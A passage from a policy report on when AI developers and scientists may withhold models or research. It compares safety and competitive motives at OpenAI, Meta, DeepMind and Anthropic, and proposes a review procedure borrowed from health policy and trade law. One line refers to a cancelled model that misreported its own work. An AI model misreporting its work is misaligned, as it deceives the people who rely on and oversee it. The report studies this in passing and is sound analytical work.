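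| | H5N1 papers, 2012 | DNA-screening paper, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needed the details | Flu laboratories and health officials in many countries | Mainly those who make or study screening software |
| Was there a fix? | None that the details would quickly provide | A software update |
| When did defenders get them? | Never through a restricted channel | Before publication |
| Who ran the channel? | Nobody | An independent non-profit |

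The 2025 case had most of the advantages that Shevlane and Dafoe attribute to computer security. A small number of companies could install the repair, and they had it before anyone published the problem. Secrecy added little or no delay to the defence, because the people building it already knew about the problem. However, the update protects only against orders placed with companies that use it.

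The arrangement does disadvantage outsiders. A scientist who wants to check the result in full has to apply to IBBIS and wait for an answer, and IBBIS may refuse. Newcomers with unusual ideas could find it harder than established laboratories do to satisfy a vetting committee. These disadvantages are modest because the central finding and the general method of testing are public. They would be much more serious if a health ministry needed the restricted data during an outbreak.

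### Restricted releases of AI models

Restricting a model is easier than restricting a document, because the developer can let people use the model without giving them a copy. On 30 September 2026, Google announced its most powerful model so far, Gemini 4 Argon, but let only a vetted group of cybersecurity experts use it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted to keep the model from hackers and collect the testers' comments before a wider release. Google also gave the US government early access.

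The restriction lasted 13 days, until the model became available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). That may be long enough to find weaknesses in a model's safeguards, but it is hardly long enough for a hospital or a bank to find the flaws in its own systems, fix them and check that everything still works.

Even after the wider release, Google kept the weights and could close accounts, and it had trained Argon to refuse requests that would help with cyberattacks. Defenders' deadline was the arrival of an open model of similar ability without those protections. On the 2026 estimates, that gives them three to seven months. Anthropic has restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of trusted organisations for longer. When AISI tested that model in April, it made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI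 had seen. By October the restriction had lasted about as long as open models' lag in hacking ability, though Kimi K3's failure to produce a single top-severity attack suggests that open models had further to go.

Restricting access disadvantages organisations outside the chosen group. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives early access to defenders it considers high-priority, such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the members as a trusted group of its cloud customers, government agencies and security partners. A town council that buys its computing elsewhere, or a volunteer who maintains widely used free software, may face the same attackers without the same help. Google warns that the alternative, a smaller open model, might struggle with complicated repairs.

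People without early access can still benefit if early users fix shared software, because everyone who runs it gets the update. They gain nothing when a bank repairs its private systems. Outside researchers also cannot test the developer's claims about the model while it is restricted, which is when the developer is deciding whether to release it.

### Leaks

All these arrangements depend on recipients keeping the secret, and no one appears to have published a measurement of how often they fail to. Ebright told Butler that the two H5N1 papers had already reached many flu researchers by February 2012, so restricting them would achieve little. This is one expert's judgement about how widely the papers had circulated, and it does not show that a hostile reader had seen them.

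The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each of 50 recipients independently had a 1% chance of leaking a document, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%. With 300 recipients, it would be about 95%. These figures are also invented, but they show why Fouchier's long list was a problem even if everyone on it was trustworthy. Shortening the list makes a leak less likely but slows the defence, because it leaves out people who could help.

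An early leak removes most of the benefit of withholding. In the illustration, if someone leaked the result after one month, attackers would have it for 11 months before the defence was ready, only one month less than if the laboratory had published. If secrecy had delayed the defence by more than a month, the laboratory would have done better to publish.

Developers that restrict a model are in the best position to measure leakage because they can record who uses it and for what. They could publish how many accounts they closed for sharing access or attempting attacks, although those figures would omit undetected misuse. IBBIS can count applications and refusals, but it cannot track a file after an approved scientist downloads it. It may never learn that the scientist shared a copy, and it cannot cut off access by closing an account, as Google can.

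## How to tell a change made for safety from one made for advantage

People can agree that secrecy would reduce a danger and still distrust a company's stated reason for it. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues asked whether AI researchers should sometimes withhold or delay hazardous work. They warned that a developer might cite security when its real motive was competitiveness.

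One way to judge whether a company made a change for safety or for advantage is to compare what it promised with what it later withheld and what it stood to gain. OpenAI has the longest and best-documented record.

### OpenAI

When OpenAI opened as a non-profit in December 2015, it said its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that it would share any patents with the world. The launch statement, quoted in Fortune (2015), said OpenAI hoped to become an institution that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

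Three weeks later, on 2 January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, emailed another founder, Elon Musk, about a blog post on whether AI should be open. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He was considering a future in which AI improves itself very quickly. If safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, he argued, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He said the "open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, not that everyone should see the science. For the time being, though, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". The email is reproduced on the website Internal Tech Emails, and VentureBeat also quoted the phrase about recruitment.

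The email gives a safety reason for closing later and a self-interested reason for staying open at first. It is better evidence of sincerity than a press release because Sutskever did not write it for the public, although he was writing to Musk, a major donor who worried about AI himself. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI did not publish the email until March 2024, when it was responding to a lawsuit by Musk. It argued that Musk had always understood that its mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that could do most of the work people do).

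OpenAI did give the public a milder version of the same idea. An early "About" page, written when OpenAI employed 60 researchers and engineers, said, "We will not keep information private for private benefit". It also said OpenAI expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". This was the clearest of OpenAI's pledges, because it allowed secrecy for safety and ruled it out for profit. OpenAI's *Charter* (2018) predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce the company's traditional publishing, but did not repeat the promise about private benefit.

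OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, the year of GPT-2's staged release, and soon began to give commercial reasons openly for restricting its models. In 2020 it sold access to GPT-3, the next model, instead of releasing it. It said that the income would pay for research, that few organisations could run such a large model themselves, and that it could respond to misuse more easily if it controlled access.

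The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) went further and withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Sutskever told *The Verge* that competition was the more salient reason for the moment, though he expected that to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly. By the standard of the "About" page, OpenAI had broken its promise, since it was now keeping information private at least partly for private benefit, though it was open about its commercial motive.

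OpenAI partly changed course two years later. In January 2025, less than two weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful open model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed. In August the company released the weights of its gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

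Competition explains the timing of OpenAI's gpt-oss release better than a fall in the hazard does, because language models had become far more capable since 2019. Fortune's *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025) quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, who said that a company in the lead has an "incredibly valuable asset" and little reason to hand it to competitors for free. A company that is behind gives up less by releasing its model and may win users. A commercial decision can still include a serious safety check. Before the release, OpenAI ran its worst-case tests of gpt-oss and concluded that the model still fell short of its "High" threshold.

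OpenAI still sells access to its best models and keeps their weights closed. On 22 July 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Within a week, OpenAI and Google had signed the industry letter supporting open weights. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that both offer mostly closed models. OpenAI could, without contradiction, support open weights in general and oppose releasing the most dangerous ones. But it could sign the letter without giving up anything, so its signature is weak evidence of what it believes.

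### What the Musk lawsuit settled

Musk's lawsuit might have settled whether OpenAI's early statements were binding. He had given the non-profit $38 million, and according to SiliconANGLE (2026), he accused it of breaking a "founding agreement" that committed it to open-sourcing its large language models. OpenAI answered that no formal founding agreement existed and that Musk, who now owned a competing AI company, was trying to harm a rival.

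In closing arguments, Musk's lawyer said that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to open sourcing and safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. A lawyer for OpenAI replied that Musk's donations had no conditions attached, as Michigan Public (2026) reports. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, according to Fortune (2026).

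The jurors therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise (*Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, Daily Journal, 2026), so the case does not prove that OpenAI kept its pledge or that it broke it. The case does show how difficult it is to enforce a pledge that a company abandons gradually. OpenAI withheld a model for nine months in 2019, sold access to another in 2020 and stopped describing its methods in 2023. A plaintiff may have little to complain of after the first step, but may miss the deadline for suing by waiting for the last.

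### Meta

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the best-known corporate case for open models in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), which he published with the weights of Llama 3.1. His arguments about safety and the concentration of power resembled those in the July 2026 letter. He also openly gave commercial reasons. Meta did not sell access to its models, so giving them away did not undercut its revenue, and he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system as it had depended on Apple's.

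The licence also protected Meta. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needed Meta's permission to use it, which Meta could refuse. The clause kept the model from Meta's largest rivals but did nothing to stop malicious individuals from using it.

Zuckerberg never promised to release everything. In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that Meta would not open-source a model if its abilities had changed in kind and releasing it seemed irresponsible. In February 2025 Meta published a framework with thresholds for dangerous abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. In his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He did not name a model that had crossed one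 of the thresholds.

On an earnings call the same day, he gave investors a second reason. He said that some models were becoming too large for most people to use, and that Meta had to consider whether releasing them would mainly help its competitors. In response to suggestions that it was retreating, Meta said its position had not changed, since it had always kept some models closed and expected to go on training both open and closed models. That is accurate, but readers of the 2024 essay had good reason to expect Meta's leading models to be open.

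In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without the weights, and said it hoped to open later versions. In July it signed the letter supporting open weights. Four days later Zuckerberg published another essay, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). This one argued for making "personal superintelligence" broadly available, which is a different promise from open weights.

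Toner's observation about leaders and followers does not fit Meta very well. By 2025 Meta's models had fallen behind those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which should have made it more willing to release them. The reason may be that Meta was now spending heavily to catch up, and a company that hopes to lead soon may not want to give its models away.

### Google DeepMind

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, built its reputation on published research. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that the laboratory had made publishing harder. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), these sources said the aim was to protect the company's edge. "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper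 was worth publishing. One researcher quoted in the extract on Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) could not imagine the company publishing "the transformer papers" now. That Google work introduced the design behind ChatGPT and most other language models.

Some of the papers DeepMind reportedly held back were unflattering rather than hazardous. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions work in which Google's own models performed worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. Papers on those weaknesses could have been hazardous, but a former employee told the *Financial Times* that the company had blocked one for fear of appearing hostile to OpenAI. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws and said it routinely publishes them under a responsible disclosure policy.

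*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. On the reported facts, DeepMind made the embargo for advantage, but the change was not opportunistic as defined earlier, because DeepMind did not give hazard as its main justification.

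DeepMind's tighter publication rules may have made it harder to attract and keep researchers. Zeki Data, a company that tracks AI researchers' careers, found that in the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind was hiring about 12 research and engineering staff for every one who left. In the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring about two. Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with the tighter rules. But Nolan also heard about rivals' cash offers, low morale and a shift from open-ended science to products. The largest group of leavers, 25%, went to Anthropic, which keeps much of its research private, so many of them presumably cared more about other things than about the freedom to publish.

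### The evidence Anthropic removed

In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, unusually deep access to the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

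Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because the arrangement let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers at least know what kind of evidence they are missing.

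Bot Mutiny lists two further limits on the review. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had explained the company's general approach in October. Some information could help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, so the company would show it to evaluators who could publish their conclusions. Anthropic gave a narrower reason for the METR redactions, saying they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

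A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full text. On 4 December Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, called the information "highly commercially sensitive" and repeated that it could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, in a letter of the same title, that this reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

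### How much a stated reason is worth

All these companies have cited safety at some point, and a company that cared only about profit would have good reason to do the same. Citing safety is therefore weak evidence of a company's motive, as an example with invented figures shows.

Suppose 200 companies stop sharing something, and half of them are sincere about safety. If 90% of the sincere companies and 80% of the insincere ones cite safety, then 90 sincere and 80 insincere companies cite it. An observer who hears one of them cite safety should think it about 53% likely (90 out of 170) that the company is sincere, which is only three points higher than the 50% they should have assumed beforehand.

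Suppose instead that the observer learns whether a company accepts outside review of its decision. If 60% of sincere companies accept and only 10% of insincere ones do, 60 of the 70 companies that accept are sincere, or about 86%. Of the 130 that refuse, 40 are sincere, so a refusal lowers the chance that a company is sincere to about 31%. Those 40 may have refused because they feared leaks.

Citing safety is weak evidence of sincerity because sincere and insincere companies do it about equally often. Accepting review is much stronger evidence because it could expose an insincere company. That evidence would weaken if companies learned that accepting review made them look good and found reviewers who would not embarrass them. If 40% of insincere companies accepted a weak form of review, acceptance would raise the chance that a company is sincere to only 60%.

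### Five tests

An outsider should therefore look for behaviour that a sincere institution would find easier than an insincere one.

**Was the trigger stated beforehand?** An institution that announces in advance what would make it withhold a result cannot invent the reason after seeing that secrecy would be profitable. OpenAI's "High" threshold is specific enough to serve as such a trigger, but its 2018 prediction that safety concerns would reduce publishing was too vague, because it could justify any amount of secrecy at any time.

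**Is only the hazardous part withheld?** The discoverers of the supposed new botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence and published the rest. An institution that also withholds harmless or embarrassing material probably has another motive. Sometimes, though, the hazardous part is hard to separate from the rest. METR found that some of Anthropic's redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing what the company wanted to protect.

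One test is whether the institution gives something up by making the change. OpenAI gave up a valuable product when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The same test applies to openness. Meta did not sell Llama, so releasing it did not prove much about the company's principles. The test is not conclusive, because a company that gives something up may have misjudged its interests, and a profitable restriction may still be necessary.

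**Can outsiders check the reason?** A reviewer whom the institution did not choose could do this on everyone else's behalf.

One test is whether openness returns when the hazard passes. A company that withheld something only because it was dangerous would then have no reason to keep it secret. This test is the hardest to fake, but it can take years, and some hazards never pass.

The table applies these tests to three changes in what AI companies share.

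| Test | GPT-4's details, 2023 | DeepMind's reported embargo, 2025 | Anthropic's redactions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger stated beforehand? | In general terms for safety. OpenAI had earlier ruled out secrecy for private benefit. | No public trigger appears in the press accounts. | Partly. In October Anthropic named commercial sensitivity as a ground for secrecy. |
| Only the hazardous part? | Doubtful. OpenAI withheld even the model's size. | No. Some papers were merely unflattering. | Unclear. METR published its conclusions but not most of its best evidence. |
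| Any cost? | Little that outsiders could see. Rivals learned less. | Possibly some lost researchers. | Some credibility. Rivals learned less. |
| Can outsiders check? | OpenAI planned to consult third parties but did not name them. | No. | METR saw the evidence, but its readers cannot. |
| Does openness return? | It had not by August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss. | After six months, whatever the hazard. | Anthropic has given no date or condition. |

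The last test is especially revealing for GPT-4. By August 2025 anyone could download gpt-oss, which did better than the original GPT-4 on many tests. It is hard to see how publishing the older model's size or hardware could still have been dangerous, yet OpenAI had not done so. Authors and newspapers were suing OpenAI over copyright, which may have given it another reason to withhold details of the training data, but not one related to public safety.

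The tests are most useful for spotting a stated reason that does not match what the company did. No set number of passes proves that a change was made for safety, because a company can fail a test for an innocent reason and some of the tests overlap. For example, a company that states a precise trigger also makes its decision easier to check.

### When both motives are real

Most companies that withhold something want both to prevent harm and to stay ahead, so it is more useful to ask whether the hazard alone would have led to the same decision. For GPT-4, Sutskever's remark about competition suggests that OpenAI would have withheld the details even if they had been harmless. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision looks different because the company gave something up by making it. Even there the motives overlap, since a model that misreports its own work is both dangerous and bad for customers.

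The people inside a company may not know which motive is stronger. Executives who believe their company is the most careful developer will naturally see its lead as good for everyone, so they can sincerely describe almost any measure that protects that lead as a safety measure. Critics such as David Sacks see regulatory capture instead. According to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*, Anthropic replied that it had never wanted a ban. But Axios reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked in July for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and methods that help China build powerful open models. Anthropic had kept its weights closed from the start, so it was not breaking a pledge, but it would gain from those controls whether or not they were justified.

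The METR redactions are the hardest case because one sentence of explanation expresses both motives, safety and advantage. Amodei called in September for companies to "pace the frontier". If AI is advancing too fast for anyone to control it safely, helping other developers go faster adds to the danger, so Anthropic has a safety reason to withhold the evidence. Withholding it also preserves Anthropic's lead over those developers, and rewording the explanation would not help an outsider tell which motive led to the redactions.

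Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if the assessment would otherwise not have been released. He also urged the US Congress to subpoena the company for the full text. Byrne's request would be a similar test. His committee does not build AI, so a confidential copy would speed up rivals only if someone leaked it. If Anthropic agrees, its conduct will fit the reason it has given. It could refuse out of a genuine fear of leaks, but it would then need to explain why it could trust METR's staff with the evidence but not a few members of Parliament under similar conditions.

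## What a legitimate procedure for changing release norms would contain

A developer's motives for changing its release norm are often mixed and hard to see, so the procedure has to produce results that people can accept without knowing those motives. Health insurers, trade negotiators and treaty lawyers have faced similar problems, and AI developers could borrow from all three.

### Reasons that the losers can accept

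The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked how a health insurer could legitimately refuse to pay for a treatment. They called their answer accountability for reasonableness and proposed it in a 1997 article, according to *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework*. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* explains that Daniels had come to believe theories of justice were too general to settle such cases. Reasonable people would keep disagreeing about who should get what, so he wanted those who lost to be able to accept the decision-maker's authority.

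A legitimate decision can be wrong. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* gives the example of a fair trial, in which someone who thinks the defendant is guilty can still accept a not-guilty verdict. An AI developer could likewise follow a good procedure and withhold a model that later proves harmless.

*Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, explains Daniels and Sabin's four conditions:

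- Relevance: the decision rests on reasons that fair-minded people agree are relevant. Fair-minded people want to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other.
- Publicity: anyone can find out what the institution decided and why.
- Revision and appeal: people can challenge the decision, and the institution can change it in response.
- Enforcement: the institution itself or a public regulator makes sure that the other conditions hold.

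The relevance condition excludes some of the reasons that AI companies give. A hospital that planned to run an open model on its own computers could accept the developer's decision to withhold the weights if publishing them would help criminals attack other hospitals. It has little reason to accept that decision if the reason is that publishing would help the developer's competitors, because the developer knew it had competitors when it made the promise. By this standard, safety could have justified withholding GPT-4's details, but not competition.

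### Leaving a promise at a price

An escape clause lets a country suspend part of a trade agreement without breaking it. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) used a mathematical model to study how large the penalty for using such a clause should be. In the model, two governments trade repeatedly, and each sometimes comes under unpredictable pressure from its own industries to block imports. In each round, a government can keep its promise, break it, or use the clause and accept a penalty, *k*, after which both resume normal trade.

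If *k*, the penalty for using the escape clause, is very low, governments use the clause so often that the agreement achieves little. If *k* is above a limit, *K*, a government under severe pressure abandons the agreement. The best penalty is high enough to discourage casual use but no higher than *K*. Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach, because governments know they can get out of a promise that becomes unbearable. For the same reason, AI developers might be more willing to promise open weights if they had an escape clause.

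The history of trade fits the model fairly well. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate exporters or face retaliation. Governments invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used antidumping duties, which exposed them to neither, more than 2,000 times after 1970. When governments created the World Trade Organization, they limited retaliation during the first three years and banned one of the informal substitutes. They still took only 20 measures under the escape clause in the next five years, compared with 333 antidumping measures between 1995 and 1997.

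AI developers would also have easy substitutes for withholding the weights. A developer could call its best model a preview that the pledge does not cover, or publish the weights under a licence that forbids most uses. A pledge's escape clause therefore has to cover any measure with much the same effect as withholding.

Unlike a government that finds it too expensive to block imports, a developer that finds it too expensive to withhold a dangerous model might put people in physical danger by publishing it. The price of withholding a model should therefore be high enough to remove the profit from secrecy, but not so high that it ruins a cautious developer. The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards* requires a country that restricts one import to try to give the affected exporters roughly equivalent benefits elsewhere. Similarly, a developer that closes one model could open another, or pay for the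 access that people have lost.

### When circumstances change

Nobody will have thought to write some hazards into a pledge. Article 62 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lets a country leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT)*, a legal note on an energy treaty, adds that countries may use the rule only in exceptional circumstances.

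Few AI developers could claim not to have foreseen the danger. OpenAI, for example, was predicting by 2018 that safety concerns would reduce its publishing. A developer that expects its models to become dangerous should write an exception for dangerous models into its pledge, and appeal to changed circumstances only for developments it did not foresee.

Article 62 also bars a country from relying on a change that its own breach caused. Suppose a developer promised to remove hacking material from its training data, didn't do it, and then announced that the model was too good at hacking to release. Under the treaty rule, the developer would still have to honor its openness pledge and release the model. That would endanger people who did nothing wrong, so it would be better to let the restriction stand and require more of the developer in return.

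The convention's rules on procedure are easier to apply to AI. A country must tell the other parties what it proposes and why, and give them at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency. It can lose the right to cite changed circumstances if it learns of them and continues to act as though the treaty still applied. By analogy, a developer that discovered a hazard in March but kept using its promise of openness to attract customers until September would lose the right to cite that hazard as a reason for breaking the promise. Countries that suspend a treaty must also avoid obstructing its resumption, so a developer that withholds weights should not sign an exclusive deal that would stop it from publishing them later.

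### Proposals for AI research

After GPT-2's staged release, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers, held two years of meetings that led to *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). The paper made six recommendations. Researchers should report more about their work, including its possible consequences and the computing power it took, and make discussion of those consequences normal. Research leaders should review possible harms early and commend people who identify them. Conferences and journals should check how seriously authors have considered the consequences, and have a separate group of experts from several fields decide whether a paper is too risky to publish.

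The Partnership on AI wanted the review of a paper's dangers kept separate from the review of how carefully its authors had discussed them, because the two require different expertise. It warned the risk reviewers not to rely only on the authors' account, since authors who feared rejection might play down the dangers. It encouraged AI researchers to explore a body like the NSABB, but noted that the NSABB served only one country and had reversed its first advice on H5N1, leaving it unclear whether anyone would have followed that advice. It also admitted that outsiders struggle to tell legitimate caution from a company protecting its technology, and suggested that authors disclose any edits their employer had made to a paper.

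*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) gives a more detailed procedure for withholding research. A committee would have to record who could misuse the material, how serious the harm might be, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, how much to release and when to reconsider. If any of these is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. Members sign a public log entry by name. Anyone can challenge the decision before a new committee, and at least half of its members must have taken no part in the first.

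Navaie's committee includes the scientist leading the study, who has an obvious stake in the result. The field may also be short of people used to checking each other's work. Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment (research on keeping AI systems' behaviour compatible with human values) and found that none cited an independent test of its central claim. The sample is small, and only one person coded it.

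Other proposals deal with evidence too sensitive to publish. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) would have NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, show such evidence to a confidential panel of five to seven people. Readers would get a summary, the reasons for any redactions and a statement of what the panel had examined. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would require high-risk organisations to submit their results to the authorities before publication. It cites American laws that classify nuclear weapons designs by default and let the government block the publication of some patent applications. The requirement would bind developers that never volunteered, but because it is meant to catch forbidden research, it does little for people who relied on a promise of openness.

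For open weights, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to offer controlled access first and publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient period. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls on developers to base release decisions on "concrete, testable safety criteria". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sorts models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone for suspension.

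Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote that framework, staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. By its account, vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and Z.AI released the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The framework mentions no outside body that decided when the evaluations were complete.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, already uses parts of such a procedure. Its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures how well AI systems resist attempts to get around their safeguards. MLCommons publishes each system's overall grade but withholds the results that would show which kinds of attack work best on that system. It showed this plan to outside experts before publication and will reconsider it for the next version.

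### Eight conditions

Neither the Partnership on AI nor Navaie asks a developer to pay for going back on a promise, which is the main thing that trade agreements add. A procedure that combined these proposals with the three theories would have eight parts:

1. A trigger written in advance. The pledge names a test, the score that would justify withholding a model and the people who run the test.
2. A short emergency hold that expires. WTO rules allow a temporary measure of up to 200 days when delay would do damage that is hard to repair. An AI developer should need much less.
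3. Reviewers without a stake. The developer does not choose them, and they do not work for its rivals.
4. Published reasons and dissents.
5. The narrowest restriction that works. If withholding one component is enough, the developer publishes the rest.
6. A hearing for those who relied on the pledge, with a right of appeal.
7. A review date. Under WTO rules, a country that plans a restriction of more than three years must review it by the midpoint.
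8. A cost for departing, which rises if the developer's own breach helped cause the hazard.

### A developer that promised open weights

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a developer called Larkspur has promised to publish the weights of every model on the day it starts selling access to that model. Larkspur may withhold the weights only if the model, with its safeguards removed, completes a simulated attack on a company network in at least three of ten attempts and no open model can already do so. Outside testers remove the safeguards before the test because anyone with the weights could do the same. Larkspur has also left $12 million with an independent trustee.

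On day 1, the testers report that Larkspur's new model succeeded in six of ten attempts, while the best open model succeeded in one. Larkspur was due to release its model the next day. It announces that it will sell access as planned but hold back the weights for up to 30 days, and it names the trigger for the delay and the date it expires.

On day 3, an outside body draws five reviewers by lot from a list that customers, security researchers and supporters of open models helped compile. Over the next nine days the reviewers repeat the tests on secure machines and get a similar result. They also discover that Larkspur had promised to remove working attack code from its training data and had skipped part of the job to save three weeks.

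The hearing takes place on day 14. A group of hospitals wants to run the model on its own computers because patient records cannot leave the building. A university team needs the weights to study how the model works internally. A security company asks for access to find and repair flaws before attackers have a similar model.

On day 22, the reviewers vote four to one to let Larkspur withhold the weights of the full model, but not those of a smaller version that failed every attack. They require Larkspur to give the hospitals the full model on locked machines and the university supervised access to the weights. The security company gets access over the internet immediately. The dissenter writes that open models will catch up within months, so the restriction will inconvenience honest users and gain little time. Larkspur publishes both opinions on day 25, along with the smaller model's weights.

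If the reviewers had needed more time, they could have extended the hold once, by 15 days, but Larkspur could not have extended it alone. If they had found no hazard, Larkspur would have had to publish or lose its whole deposit. The weights would not have been published automatically when the hold expired, because nobody could recall the weights if the reviewers later found a danger.

Under the pledge, Larkspur pays $1 million a month for a justified restriction. It earns an extra $800,000 a month by selling access to customers who would otherwise run the model themselves, so withholding the weights would normally cost it a net $200,000 a month. Because its own breach contributed to the hazard, it pays double, $2 million a month. The trustee spends the money on the hospitals' machines and on repairing the flaws the security company finds.

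A small company had designed a product around the promised weights, but nobody told it about the hearing, so it appeals on day 40. A panel with three new members gives it the same terms as the hospitals. At the first review, on day 120, the best open model succeeds in two of ten attempts, and the reviewers extend the restriction for 60 days. By day 180, a new open model succeeds in seven of ten. Withholding Larkspur's weights no longer protects anyone, so the reviewers end the restriction and Larkspur publishes them.

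Six months of payments have used up the $12 million. Counting its extra income, Larkspur has lost $7.2 million, compared with $1.2 million if it had cleaned its training data as promised. The calculation depends on how much a company gains from secrecy. If the true gain were $3 million a month, Larkspur would have profited even at the double rate, so the trustee would need to see its accounts.

### Six decisions scored

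Health policy researchers have graded real decisions in a similar way. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* assessed a programme for managing hospital waiting times against Daniels and Sabin's conditions. It found that the panels mostly used sensible reasons but never spelled them out or applied them consistently, and judged the relevance condition "only partially satisfied".

The scores below are this report's own judgement, based on the public record. A dash means the condition does not apply, because the March 2012 decision ended a restriction.

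| Condition | H5N1, Dec 2011 | H5N1, Mar 2012 | Funding pause, 2014 | GPT-2, 2019 | GPT-4, 2023 | Cryptography, Dec 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger written in advance | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Short hold that expires | No | – | No | Partly | No | No |
| Reviewers without a stake | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Published reasons and dissents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
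| Narrowest restriction | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Unclear |
| Hearing for those who relied on openness | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Review date | No | – | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Cost for departing | No | – | No | No | No | No |

A general warning or set of criteria counts as "partly" for the trigger. NSABB members, for example, used a framework the board had already developed for weighing risks and benefits, but it had no threshold that an author could have checked beforehand. The 2014 pause is a looser comparison than the others because it stopped experiments rather than publication.

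The March 2012 decision scores best, although six members thought it was wrong and the public never learned what was in the classified briefing. The GPT-2 release does better than the GPT-4 release mainly because OpenAI explained its doubts, released the model in stages and said when it would reconsider, none of which the law required.

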